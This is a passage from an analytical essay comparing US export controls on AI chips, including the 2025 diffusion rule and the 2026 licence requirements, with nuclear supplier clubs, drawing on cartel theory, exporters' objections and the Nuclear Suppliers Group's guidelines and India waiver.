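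Governments made a version of this complaint when the AI diffusion rule appeared in January 2025. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were in the top tier. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, replied the same day that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They objected that the United States had put close partners in the wrong tier, but did not claim that every country should have equal access.

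It was hard to explain by their export controls why Washington put Poland, Switzerland and India in the second tier. Poland and Switzerland belong to all five supplier clubs, and India to three. The clubs had accepted them as fit to handle missile parts and precursors for chemical weapons, and Poland was also a NATO ally. Washington may have doubted how well they guarded chips. But BIS had published no test for moving up, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complained, so a second-tier country couldn't tell whether it was there because its security was poor or because it wasn't close enough to the United States.

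The licence requirement of November 2026 was more clearly connected to conduct. It followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports how the Southeast Asian governments concerned responded. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws, and that it was going over the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the measure and asking its industry about the effect on investment.

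Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. Indonesian officials had already raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no processors in them.

In the statements that Ang reports, no government appeals to a right to technology or mentions discrimination. The governments may have thought the licences reasonable. But their restraint is poor evidence of consent, because they may also have decided that a country under suspicion, which needs chips for its data centres, gains little by criticising the government that issues the licences.

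The evidence against Megaspeed justifies close checks on it and on companies that operate like it. But the rule covers whole countries, though it can exempt buyers there that are headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian data centre company with a spotless record therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia may not need. The Malaysian company cannot earn the exemption through good conduct, because the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered.

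## The cartel argument: clubs protect the strongest states' advantage

Some political scientists think unequal treatment is how the system works, though buyers who complain of favouritism usually see it as a fair rule applied unfairly. On their account, the most powerful states collude to keep a dangerous and useful technology to themselves, and they offer other states only the terms needed to stop them from acquiring it. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, calls the nuclear powers a "nuclear cartel" that used the Nuclear Suppliers Group to bring in the other exporters.

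### How far a supplier club resembles a cartel

In an ordinary cartel, competing producers agree to sell less so that the price rises and they all earn more. But each member can earn even more by secretly selling extra at the high price while the others hold back. If enough members do this, the price falls and the cartel collapses. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members can detect cheating and make it unprofitable.

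Supplier clubs face a similar temptation. Gheorghe (2019), studying the nuclear market from 1945 to 2014, argues that sellers want market share above all, and that a buyer can play them off against one another. A buyer who asks four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose among 210 combinations. A club's common conditions leave the buyer less to bargain over.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years after its members split in the late 1970s. According to Verdier, the split was between the United States, Canada and Australia, which controlled most of the uranium supply, and France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, which were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for foreign buyers. A price cartel can flood the market to punish a member that cheats, but a supplier club can hardly do that, because it was set up to keep enrichment plants from spreading.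 Discipline therefore has to come mostly from great powers that can threaten to withhold fuel, arms or protection.

The cartel comparison fails when it comes to money. An oil cartel limits total sales, whoever the buyers are, and profits from the higher price. A supplier club limits who may buy and sets no price, and its members lose a sale each time they refuse a buyer. A price cartel also wouldn't sell as widely as possible to gain control over its buyers, but Gheorghe notes that great powers unable to form a nuclear cartel may export to as many countries as possible to control how they use the technology.

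So if the clubs are cartels, they must protect something other than revenue. Most likely they protect the position of the states that have nuclear weapons, which gives those states influence over states that don't. Only five of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 members are nuclear-weapon states, so the cartel argument is mainly about how those five use the club and applies less to the other 43.

### Why rivals would collude

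The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and each could have gained by arming its own allies. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why they cooperated. The model combines two older views of the treaty, as a grand bargain in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for benefits, and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed.

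In this model, most states prefer a world where neither they nor their neighbours have nuclear weapons to one where everybody does. But they will renounce the weapons only if they expect their neighbours to do the same. In 1963, Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly and had no wish to, but that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got one.

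A few states want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, and somebody has to coerce them to stop. A superpower that tries this alone carries the whole burden, and its rival can take advantage by helping the state under pressure, so both superpowers have to act together. Even then, they can manage it only if there are few such states. There are few because the others expect the rule to be enforced, so the bargain and the cartel depend on each other.

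Into the 1960s, each superpower still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think France and China changed this. Both became harder for their patrons to manage after they acquired the bomb, and Washington and Moscow concluded that nuclear-armed allies were more trouble than they had expected. Coe and Vaynman call the result "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They support the claim with records of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

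Historians have questioned the motive. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of this and related work, Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, not China, and that once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, both sides urgently needed to stabilise Europe. He also cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. This is good evidence for Nuti's account of the Soviet side. In that account, the two powers still made an arrangement at a third country's expense, but they did so to avoid a war as well as to keep a privilege.

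The weaker states also helped shape the treaty. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's origins, finds that Soviet-American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. States without nuclear weapons got some of their preferences into the text, helped by parallel talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. This counts against a pure cartel, but not against Coe and Vaynman's model, which requires the willing majority to get something.

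### One general deal, some separate deals, and exclusion

Coe and Vaynman explain why great powers act together. Verdier assumes that they do, treats them as a single buyer of other states' promises not to build nuclear weapons, and asks how they can get those promises while giving as little as possible in return.

The price of that promise depends on the state's neighbours. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to arm. If only one does, it gains an advantage *z*, less the cost *c* of the weapons, and the other loses *z*. If both arm, the advantages cancel out and each has merely spent *c*. If neither arms, both get zero. When *z* is larger than *c*, each does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither armed. To persuade a state to renounce the bomb, the founders must offer a reward *a* that satisfies:

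*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

Here *d* is the harm they will do to a state that refuses to join. A state with a bitter rival therefore needs a larger inducement to join, while a state that would struggle to afford nuclear weapons needs a smaller one. A credible threat against those who stay out reduces the inducement every state needs. Verdier adds a second penalty, for states that join and then cheat. This penalty has to be harsher when the rivalry is greater or inspectors are more likely to miss the cheating.

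The founders can offer inducements through a treaty, which gives every state the same terms and takes only one negotiation. But terms generous enough for the most reluctant signatory give all the others more than they need. Separate deals give each state only what it needs, but each takes a new negotiation. Verdier shows that the least burdensome solution for the founders can be a mixture of a modest treaty for every state that will accept it, separate deals for harder cases, and exclusion for states that ask more than their promise is worth.

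Some invented numbers illustrate how this sorts states into classes. A leading power values each promise at 10, and negotiating any agreement, whether with one state or many, costs it 2. Twenty willing states would accept a reward of 1 each, five reluctant states want 5, and two holdouts want 15. The power has three ways to win over the first 25:

| Method | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
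| One treaty paying every state 5 | 25 × 5 + 2 | 127 |
| A separate deal with every state | 20 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 25 × 2 | 95 |
| A treaty paying every state 1, plus separate deals worth 4 more to the five reluctant states | 25 × 1 + 2 + 5 × (4 + 2) | 57 |

The treaty with five separate deals costs much less than the alternatives. Adding a holdout would cost another 17 (15 for its price and 2 for the negotiation) for a promise worth 10, so the leading power leaves both holdouts out. It may also pay to punish them, because the threat of punishment lowers the cost of winning over other states.

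None of the 27 states has done anything wrong. The holdouts may be as peaceful as the rest but have worse neighbours. Their treatment also depends on what the leading power wants. Verdier gives every promise the same value, but suppose the leading power comes to need one of the holdouts as an ally, so that a deal with it is worth 20. The holdout then gets its deal without changing its behaviour. India's 2008 waiver, which let it keep its weapons, may have come about in a similar way.

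Verdier counts Mexico, Senegal and Morocco among the states that needed only the treaty. South Korea also needed threats and promises. When it planned to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, Washington threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep American troops in the country. India's condition was that the nuclear powers disarm, which Verdier thinks they could not do. They win over many of their allies by promising to protect them, and seriously disarming would make that promise less believable.

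This gives the holders a practical reason to exempt themselves, because the protection their arsenals provide helps persuade other states not to build their own. For Verdier, the division that Singh called apartheid is efficient. But the holders could probably make large cuts before their allies stopped believing in that protection, so the argument does not justify neglecting their treaty promise to negotiate.

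Verdier tested the model against treaty ratification dates for up to 157 countries. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the chance by 71 per cent. The exception was the Rio Pact, an inter-American defence treaty whose members ratified more slowly. Verdier cannot explain why. During the suppliers' split of 1977 to 1991, countries ratified at about half the usual rate.

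These results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that threatened states want the bomb and protected states need it less. Ratification dates can't show whether the founders decided that bringing in a particular state wasn't worth what it would take. The superpowers also offered most of their guarantees for reasons other than winning signatures. NATO, for example, is 19 years older than the treaty.

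### Collusion or common security?

Scheinman (2021) attributes the same cooperation to security, an explanation that involves no wish to protect a privilege. China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed Washington, and Moscow saw a benefit in keeping the bomb from Germany and Japan. On this view, the strongest states lead because they have the means to, and they treat other states unequally because some are more dangerous than others. The same dispute applies to the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe credits an easing of superpower rivalry, while a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international historians, suggests instead that India's nuclear test made suppliers more aware of the risk.

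Much of the record fits both the security explanation and the cartel explanation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's growth from seven members to 48 could mean that more governments recognised the danger of proliferation, or that a cartel had to admit each new seller before it undercut the rest. The explanations differ more clearly over exemptions. If the rules serve common security, a state that behaves well should get easier terms, whoever its allies are. Under the cartel explanation, exemptions should go to states that are powerful, useful or hard to coerce, even when others have behaved just as well.

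Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that Washington coerced or persuaded into giving up nuclear programmes during the Cold War. With Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it made deals to keep their arsenals out of sight. All six had ties to the United States, so those ties alone don't explain the difference, but Washington's bargaining power explains part of it. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, which made threats against them effective, whereas Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China.

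Supporters of the security explanation can answer that a hidden arsenal is less likely than a tested one to provoke a state's neighbours. The 2017 forum also reviews work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who argue that the deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan continued American nonproliferation policy after prevention had failed. This is a good defence of making a deal at that stage, but it does not show that Washington had earlier tried as hard to stop these states as it did others. Julia Macdonald suspects in her review that Washington would have pressed the three states harder had they mattered less.

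It would be good evidence against the cartel argument if the strongest states accepted limits that required them to give up something important. For example, they might open all their nuclear material to inspectors or apply a rule to an ally they badly need. Limits that require little sacrifice are weaker evidence. The Australia Group's members have renounced chemical and biological weapons, but a state with nuclear weapons, or a nuclear-armed protector, may not give up much by doing so. Members also lose sales when they restrict exports, but a state trying to preserve a monopoly would accept that loss too.

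The security explanation also predicts that clubs will stop restricting outsiders that meet the stated security conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted Argentina, Brazil and South Africa after they met its conditions. The AI diffusion rule fits the cartel argument better, because it would have kept limits on middle-tier companies even if they met BIS's security requirements.

Coe and Vaynman's model does not fit the chip rule well, because it requires rivals to cooperate, and the United States wrote the rule largely to keep advanced chips from China. Verdier's model requires only one dominant supplier. Countries in the middle tier got a standard allowance, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. This resembles a general offer with a separate deal on top, and Washington's later chip deals with individual governments rely even more on separate bargaining.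 The top tier is harder to explain. In Verdier's model the most willing states get the smallest reward, but under the diffusion rule America's closest allies got unlimited access. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could perhaps have demanded this, since the chip industry depends on their companies, but New Zealand was also in the top tier and had no such leverage.

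## The exporters' argument: restricting friendly buyers sends them to rivals

Some opposition to export limits comes from inside the countries that set them. Companies that make the technology, and some officials, argue that a refused buyer usually finds another seller, who may ask fewer questions, and that the country that refused loses both the order and its influence over the buyer. People can hold this view without thinking the limits are unfair.

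Brazil's nuclear programme is an early example. Brazil had ordered its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Brazilians then came to see the United States as an unreliable fuel supplier that seemed to be deliberately stalling their programme. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in June 1975 to supply eight reactors, along with plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The deal was worth about 12 billion marks, the largest single export in German history.

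Washington had asked Bonn to wait until the supplier countries could agree on a common policy. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records the West German ambassador's reply that his government doubted they could. West German officials also said that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the other plants, according to *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. A seller that refused the sensitive part of the order would therefore have lost all of it. *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reports that people in Brazil attributed the American objections to frustration at losing a lucrative contract and a wish to keep Brazil dependent.

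The episode only partly supports the exporters' argument. Another supplier did take the order, but fifty years after the deal only one of the eight reactors was running. The United States could also persuade other suppliers to refuse such orders instead of selling more itself, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met that same spring. That option is hardly available for AI chips, because the most likely alternative supplier is China, the main target of the limits.

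### Who objected to the tiers, and what they had at stake

Nvidia objected as soon as the AI diffusion rule appeared in January 2025. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote in a company statement that the rule would do nothing for American security and would weaken the country's competitiveness. He complained that officials had drafted it in secret and that it covered technology already common in gaming PCs. Nvidia sold most of the chips in question, so capping a country's purchases in practice capped Nvidia's sales there.

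Ordinary users would have faced less of a burden than the point about gaming PCs implies. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) notes that a middle-tier buyer could have imported about 1,700 H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, without a licence. At the prices Harithas uses, those chips would have cost more than $40 million.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a narrower objection in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025. He supported keeping advanced chips from adversaries and wanted to retain the rule's security standards for data centres, but he objected to the numerical caps on countries such as Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. He wrote that customers there would look elsewhere if they couldn't be sure of buying more computing power in later years. The rule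 would then become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", helping it spread abroad much as Chinese 5G equipment had a decade earlier.

Microsoft had data centres in many of the capped countries and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. The standards that Smith wanted to keep posed little threat to it. Harithas points out that big American cloud companies already had most of the necessary compliance systems, while many middle-tier firms would have had to build them. A rule with standards but no caps would have suited Microsoft very well, though the standards were also the part of the rule with the strongest security justification.

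Oracle, another American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the rule's 7 per cent limit for a single middle-tier country. An Oracle executive published three blog posts against the rule between December 2024 and February 2025.

The Commerce Department adopted much of this argument when it dropped the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The department also promotes American exports, so it had a commercial interest of its own, and its new leaders had a political reason to reject a Biden policy.

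Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, promised American technology to "trusted foreign countries", which leaves Washington to decide which countries qualify. On the same day, BIS issued guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, the guidance treated their use anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls. So the department used threats as well as open sales to keep buyers away from China.

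Other companies welcomed the change. Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, told a Senate committee that the company was happy to see the rule go. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", with some guardrails. Both companies stood to gain from foreign sales, but their forecast could still be right, since sellers usually know their customers better than officials do. However, neither Finkle nor Smith named a customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier.

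### How a capped country might drift away

Harithas, who did not sell chips, gives a more careful account of how restricted buyers would turn to rivals. Harithas concedes that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short run, so at first a capped country would take every American chip it could get. Its government would probably reserve them for national projects, and might pool them with its neighbours. But it would know that its plans depended on Washington's goodwill, and that the rule would keep it a generation behind however much it invested. Harithas compares this with 2019, when American sanctions on Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, drove Beijing to seek self-sufficiency.

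Harithas argues that people resent being forbidden to try much more than being unlikely to win. Countries could therefore resent the caps even if, as defenders could say, few of them were ever going to lead in AI. Over several years, a resentful government with money would look for other suppliers, most obviously China.

A restricted country could also rely more on open-weight models. The rule didn't cover published weights, so the country could avoid the control on weights by publishing whatever it trained. But Harithas argues that it would probably have to rent the computing power, and a cautious chip owner would refuse because they couldn't know in advance whether the country would keep its promise to publish. Building on models that others have already published is easier, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of them.

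In what Harithas calls a "Third Way", several middle-tier countries would develop a supply chain together, without trying to match Nvidia. They might design chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, a chip standard anyone can use freely, and make them in factories they already have. This is a distant prospect, since most work on RISC-V chips for AI was at an early stage.

In the short run, the caps might also have tied these countries more closely to American companies. A company that has borrowed billions to build a data centre can't leave it empty while it waits for a licence. Harithas expects that many owners would have leased their space to American cloud companies, which could bring in chips under their own permits. Customers would then have built their software around Nvidia's tools, and moving to Huawei later would have meant retraining staff and rewriting applications.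 Harithas doubts that these ties would have lasted once alternatives improved or complying became more burdensome than switching.

Nobody can test the forecast directly, because BIS never enforced the caps. Harithas also wrongly expected the Trump administration to keep the rule and probably expand it. Buyers' behavior since then is only indirect evidence.

### What China could sell by late 2026

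The usual reply to the drift argument is that capped countries had no other supplier to turn to, which was largely true in February 2025. By Harithas's figures, Nvidia's best chip was about six to eight times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected China to have made 1.8 million of Huawei's chips by the end of that year, and American companies to have installed 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone.

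By September 2026 Huawei had better chips but could not meet demand for them. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components. US controls had cut it off from the latest foreign memory chips. Leading Chinese developers still trained their models mostly on Nvidia hardware and used more Chinese chips to run the finished models. Huawei was trying to make up for weaker chips by linking as many as 100,000 of them, and it promised to double computing power with each generation, the next of which goes on sale in 2027.

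Huawei had barely begun to export its Ascend chips by August 2026, when it offered to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 of them. This would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, after more than a year of attempts (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The offer was equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, a small fraction of what Egypt could have imported under the diffusion rule's cap. DeepSeek was planning to install about 80 times as many Ascend chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

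Even this small offer led the State Department to begin organising a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and in September Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, as Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. A buyer may benefit from a rival supplier without switching, as long as the American government thinks it might switch.

Malaysia came closer to switching. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth $494 million, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026). It had signed nothing, but it would have been the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia was under no cap at the time, so a cap can't explain its interest. The project was meant to give the country more control over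 its data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Malaysian officials may also have expected American limits to return, as they did in November. That month Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country had a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021.

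Huawei's sales campaign extended beyond the middle tier. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to launch its chips in South Korea, which had been in the top tier.

So the reply still holds for a country that wants to train powerful models. It is weaker for one that only wants to run existing models on a modest national system, since a few thousand Huawei chips might be enough. It also doesn't address the point about open-weight models, because a country can run a Chinese model on American chips.

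The November 2026 restrictions may change the market. Nvidia halted shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). In early December, Reuters (2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones. Their orders affect what is available to the friendly buyers Smith had in mind. In the short run, the orders will probably use up chips that China could have exported, but they may eventually pay for the factories that make large exports possible.

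How much it matters that buyers switch to rival suppliers depends on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to limit a country's computing power, a buyer who settles for weaker Huawei chips still ends up with less of it. But the switch defeats a cap meant to monitor how the chips are used or to keep other countries dependent on American technology.

### Where the four views part

Suppliers, recipients, exporters and those who see the clubs as cartels disagree partly about fairness, which the historical record cannot settle. But they also make conflicting claims about how these regimes work.

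Some suppliers defend limits on newcomers as a first step, but that defense depends on the technology's existing holders limiting themselves next, and recipients say the nuclear powers have not done so. Those who see supplier clubs as cartels argue that holders accept only limits that require them to give up little, so what holders gave up matters more than how many rules they signed.

The four views also differ on whether states earn their exceptions or get them as friends. Suppliers point to good conduct, while recipients and cartel theorists suspect that usefulness counts for more. Smith's complaint that Washington had put "American friends" in the wrong tier assumes that friends deserve better terms. The best evidence comes from pairs of states with similar records, where the rule-makers needed only one of the two.

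Exporters assume that if one country refuses a sale, another will make it. Defenders of the clubs think members can keep to common rules, while cartel theorists think they will do so only under pressure from a great power. West Germany signed its deal with Brazil two months after the suppliers' first meeting, but before the group had agreed on guidelines. A fairer test is what members did after they had agreed on rules, when refusing a buyer meant losing a large order or when members had become enemies.

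The remaining question is whether the controls slow anyone down. Suppliers and cartel theorists both assume that they do, since controls that delay nobody would not protect a cartel. Many recipients agree that the controls cause delay but say that it affects factories and hospitals as well as weapons. Exporters fear that any delay is short and that rivals use it to build an industry of their own. Judging between these views requires comparing what a restricted country achieved with what it would have achieved if it could buy freely, and then measuring what rival suppliers gained.

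## Do the nuclear rules bind the states that wrote them?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had fifty years to exempt its members and friendly states from its rules. It publishes those rules, so outsiders can check how far it has done so.

### From India's test to the 2011 rules

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use these supplies only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Sellers wanted less ambiguous promises. In January 1978, after three years of meetings, they sent the IAEA common guidelines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) lists France, Japan and the United States among the senders, along with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany.

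The guidelines required buyers to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's defence that its explosion was peaceful. Buyers also had to give IAEA inspectors access to the goods but, as under the Zangger conditions, not to anything they had built for themselves.

Members closed that gap in Warsaw in April 1992, when they made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales and adopted the dual-use list. Buyers had some part in the safeguards condition. The group's official history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), traces it to a committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1990 review conference, where states without nuclear weapons had seats. In 1994 members added a principle that overrides the rest. A seller must be satisfied that a sale won't help spread nuclear weapons, even if the buyer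 has signed every relevant treaty.

Members had promised only to "exercise restraint" in exporting plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) sets out the conditions they agreed on that year. The buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully, follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, and accept permanent safeguards on the plant. For an enrichment plant, the seller should also seek a promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The seller should, as far as practicable, supply equipment that the buyer can run but not copy.

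Two details of the 2011 text favour some members. Buyers need an Additional Protocol, but a regional system of nuclear accounting is enough until they have one. Argentina and Brazil, both members, had such a system and had not accepted the protocol. The group needs unanimous consent to change its guidelines. The text also lets partners in joint enrichment companies share manufacturing know-how that members should normally withhold from other buyers. The best-known such company, Urenco, has British, Dutch and German owners. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) reports that members reviewed part of the enrichment arrangements in 2024 and left it unchanged.

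### Who escapes the conditions

The opening clause of the guidelines contains a much larger exemption. It applies the guidelines' basic principles to peaceful nuclear transfers "to any non-nuclear-weapon State". Only the controls on resale cover transfers to every country, including nuclear-weapon states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines Part 1* page still gives the same scope.

Suppose a South Korean company sells one reactor vessel to Japan and another to Britain. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, Japan can receive its vessel only because it has opened all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The group sets no such condition for Britain. Both countries are members of the group and allies of the United States, but Britain tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and Japan has never had one.

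| Status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China: no full-scope safeguards needed | None |
| Party without nuclear weapons | Japan, Germany, Brazil and 40 others: full-scope safeguards | Indonesia, Egypt and most other states: full-scope safeguards |
| Never joined | None | India: waiver. Pakistan and Israel: generally no new trigger-list sales |

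So the exemption depends on whether a state had nuclear weapons by the treaty's cut-off date, not on membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This supports the suppliers' claim that they accept their own rules, at least for 43 of the 48 members. Germany and Japan have large nuclear industries that are inspected more heavily than their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states.

Defenders can say that the group copied this division from Article III.2 of the treaty, but the group was free to ask for more, as it did in 1992 with full-scope safeguards. Individual sellers may also add their own conditions. Australia, for example, sells uranium to China only for use in facilities that China has made eligible for IAEA inspection.

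The 2011 conditions for enrichment plants show how much difference the opening clause makes. Urenco runs an enrichment plant in New Mexico with European centrifuge technology. In December 2020 the plant was reporting its nuclear material accounts to the IAEA, but inspectors were not checking the plant. A country without nuclear weapons that wanted the same plant would first have to put all its nuclear material under safeguards.

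### Inspections that nuclear-weapon states volunteer for

The five nuclear-weapon states accept some inspections. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, industrial countries such as West Germany worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian facilities too, and the other three later made offers of their own. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still gives this reason in *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. The offers were meant to make competition fairer, since inspections cannot stop a state from acquiring weapons it already has.

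A nuclear-weapon state gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The American list had close to 300 facilities in December 2020, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA had selected only about 20 since 1980 and was then inspecting just one, a vault for nuclear material at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. The United States can also take a facility off the list whenever it chooses, and can keep inspectors away from information it considers sensitive.

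Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, reports that Britain excludes material from inspection only for reasons of national security, and that the United States makes all its civilian facilities eligible for it. The IAEA therefore conducts few inspections partly by choice. Its budget is limited, and inspectors might find a secret weapons programme in Germany but can learn little that matters at an American power station, because the United States may lawfully make bombs elsewhere.

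This is a good reason to send inspectors to Germany first, but it also means the offers have done little to make competition fairer. A German fuel factory is under permanent inspection, while an American one usually only submits its accounts or does nothing.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that inspected material in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Those states can therefore remove material from inspection without breaking any promise, but Germany or Japan would violate the treaty by withdrawing material to make a weapon.

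Before the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. The suppliers' condition for buyers covers all nuclear material in "peaceful activities", which are the only nuclear activities a country without nuclear weapons has. The same condition would demand less of the nuclear-weapon states. The United States, for example, could open every civilian plant to inspectors without showing them any warheads. The main burdens would be money, paperwork and the loss of the right to move civilian material into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have not accepted even this, which counts against the view that they apply to themselves whatever rules they can safely accept.

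### What India promised in 2008

The treaty counts India as a non-nuclear-weapon state because India first tested a weapon after 1966. Under the 1992 condition, India therefore could not buy a reactor from members without opening even its weapons sites to inspectors.

In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore civilian nuclear trade. The United States then had to change its own law and persuade the 44 other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to release India from the condition.

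According to the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), India offered to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would match its export controls to the group's lists and guidelines, and would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would also continue the moratorium on nuclear testing it declared after its 1998 tests, and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

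Some of India's commitments were new, notably the separation of facilities and the inspections that followed. The moratorium on nuclear testing was ten years old. Security Council Resolution 1540 also already required India to have effective export controls, though not to follow the group's own lists.

### How the group reached consensus

The suppliers met in Vienna in August 2008 without agreeing, and met again on 4 September. According to the Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group*, more than a dozen members at first tried to stop the waiver. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the effort to tighten the waiver. They wanted to end trade automatically if India tested another weapon and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing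 technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption.

On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the country's promises, including the test moratorium. One European diplomat called this the turning point, according to a report from Vienna, *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008). The objectors wanted Mukherjee's statement to be a formal condition, but India refused. Negotiators agreed to mention it in the sentence that introduces the waiver. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep their own options for enriching uranium open, so they added the words "without prejudice to national positions". Indian officials thought this wording weakened the link between the promises and the permission to trade.

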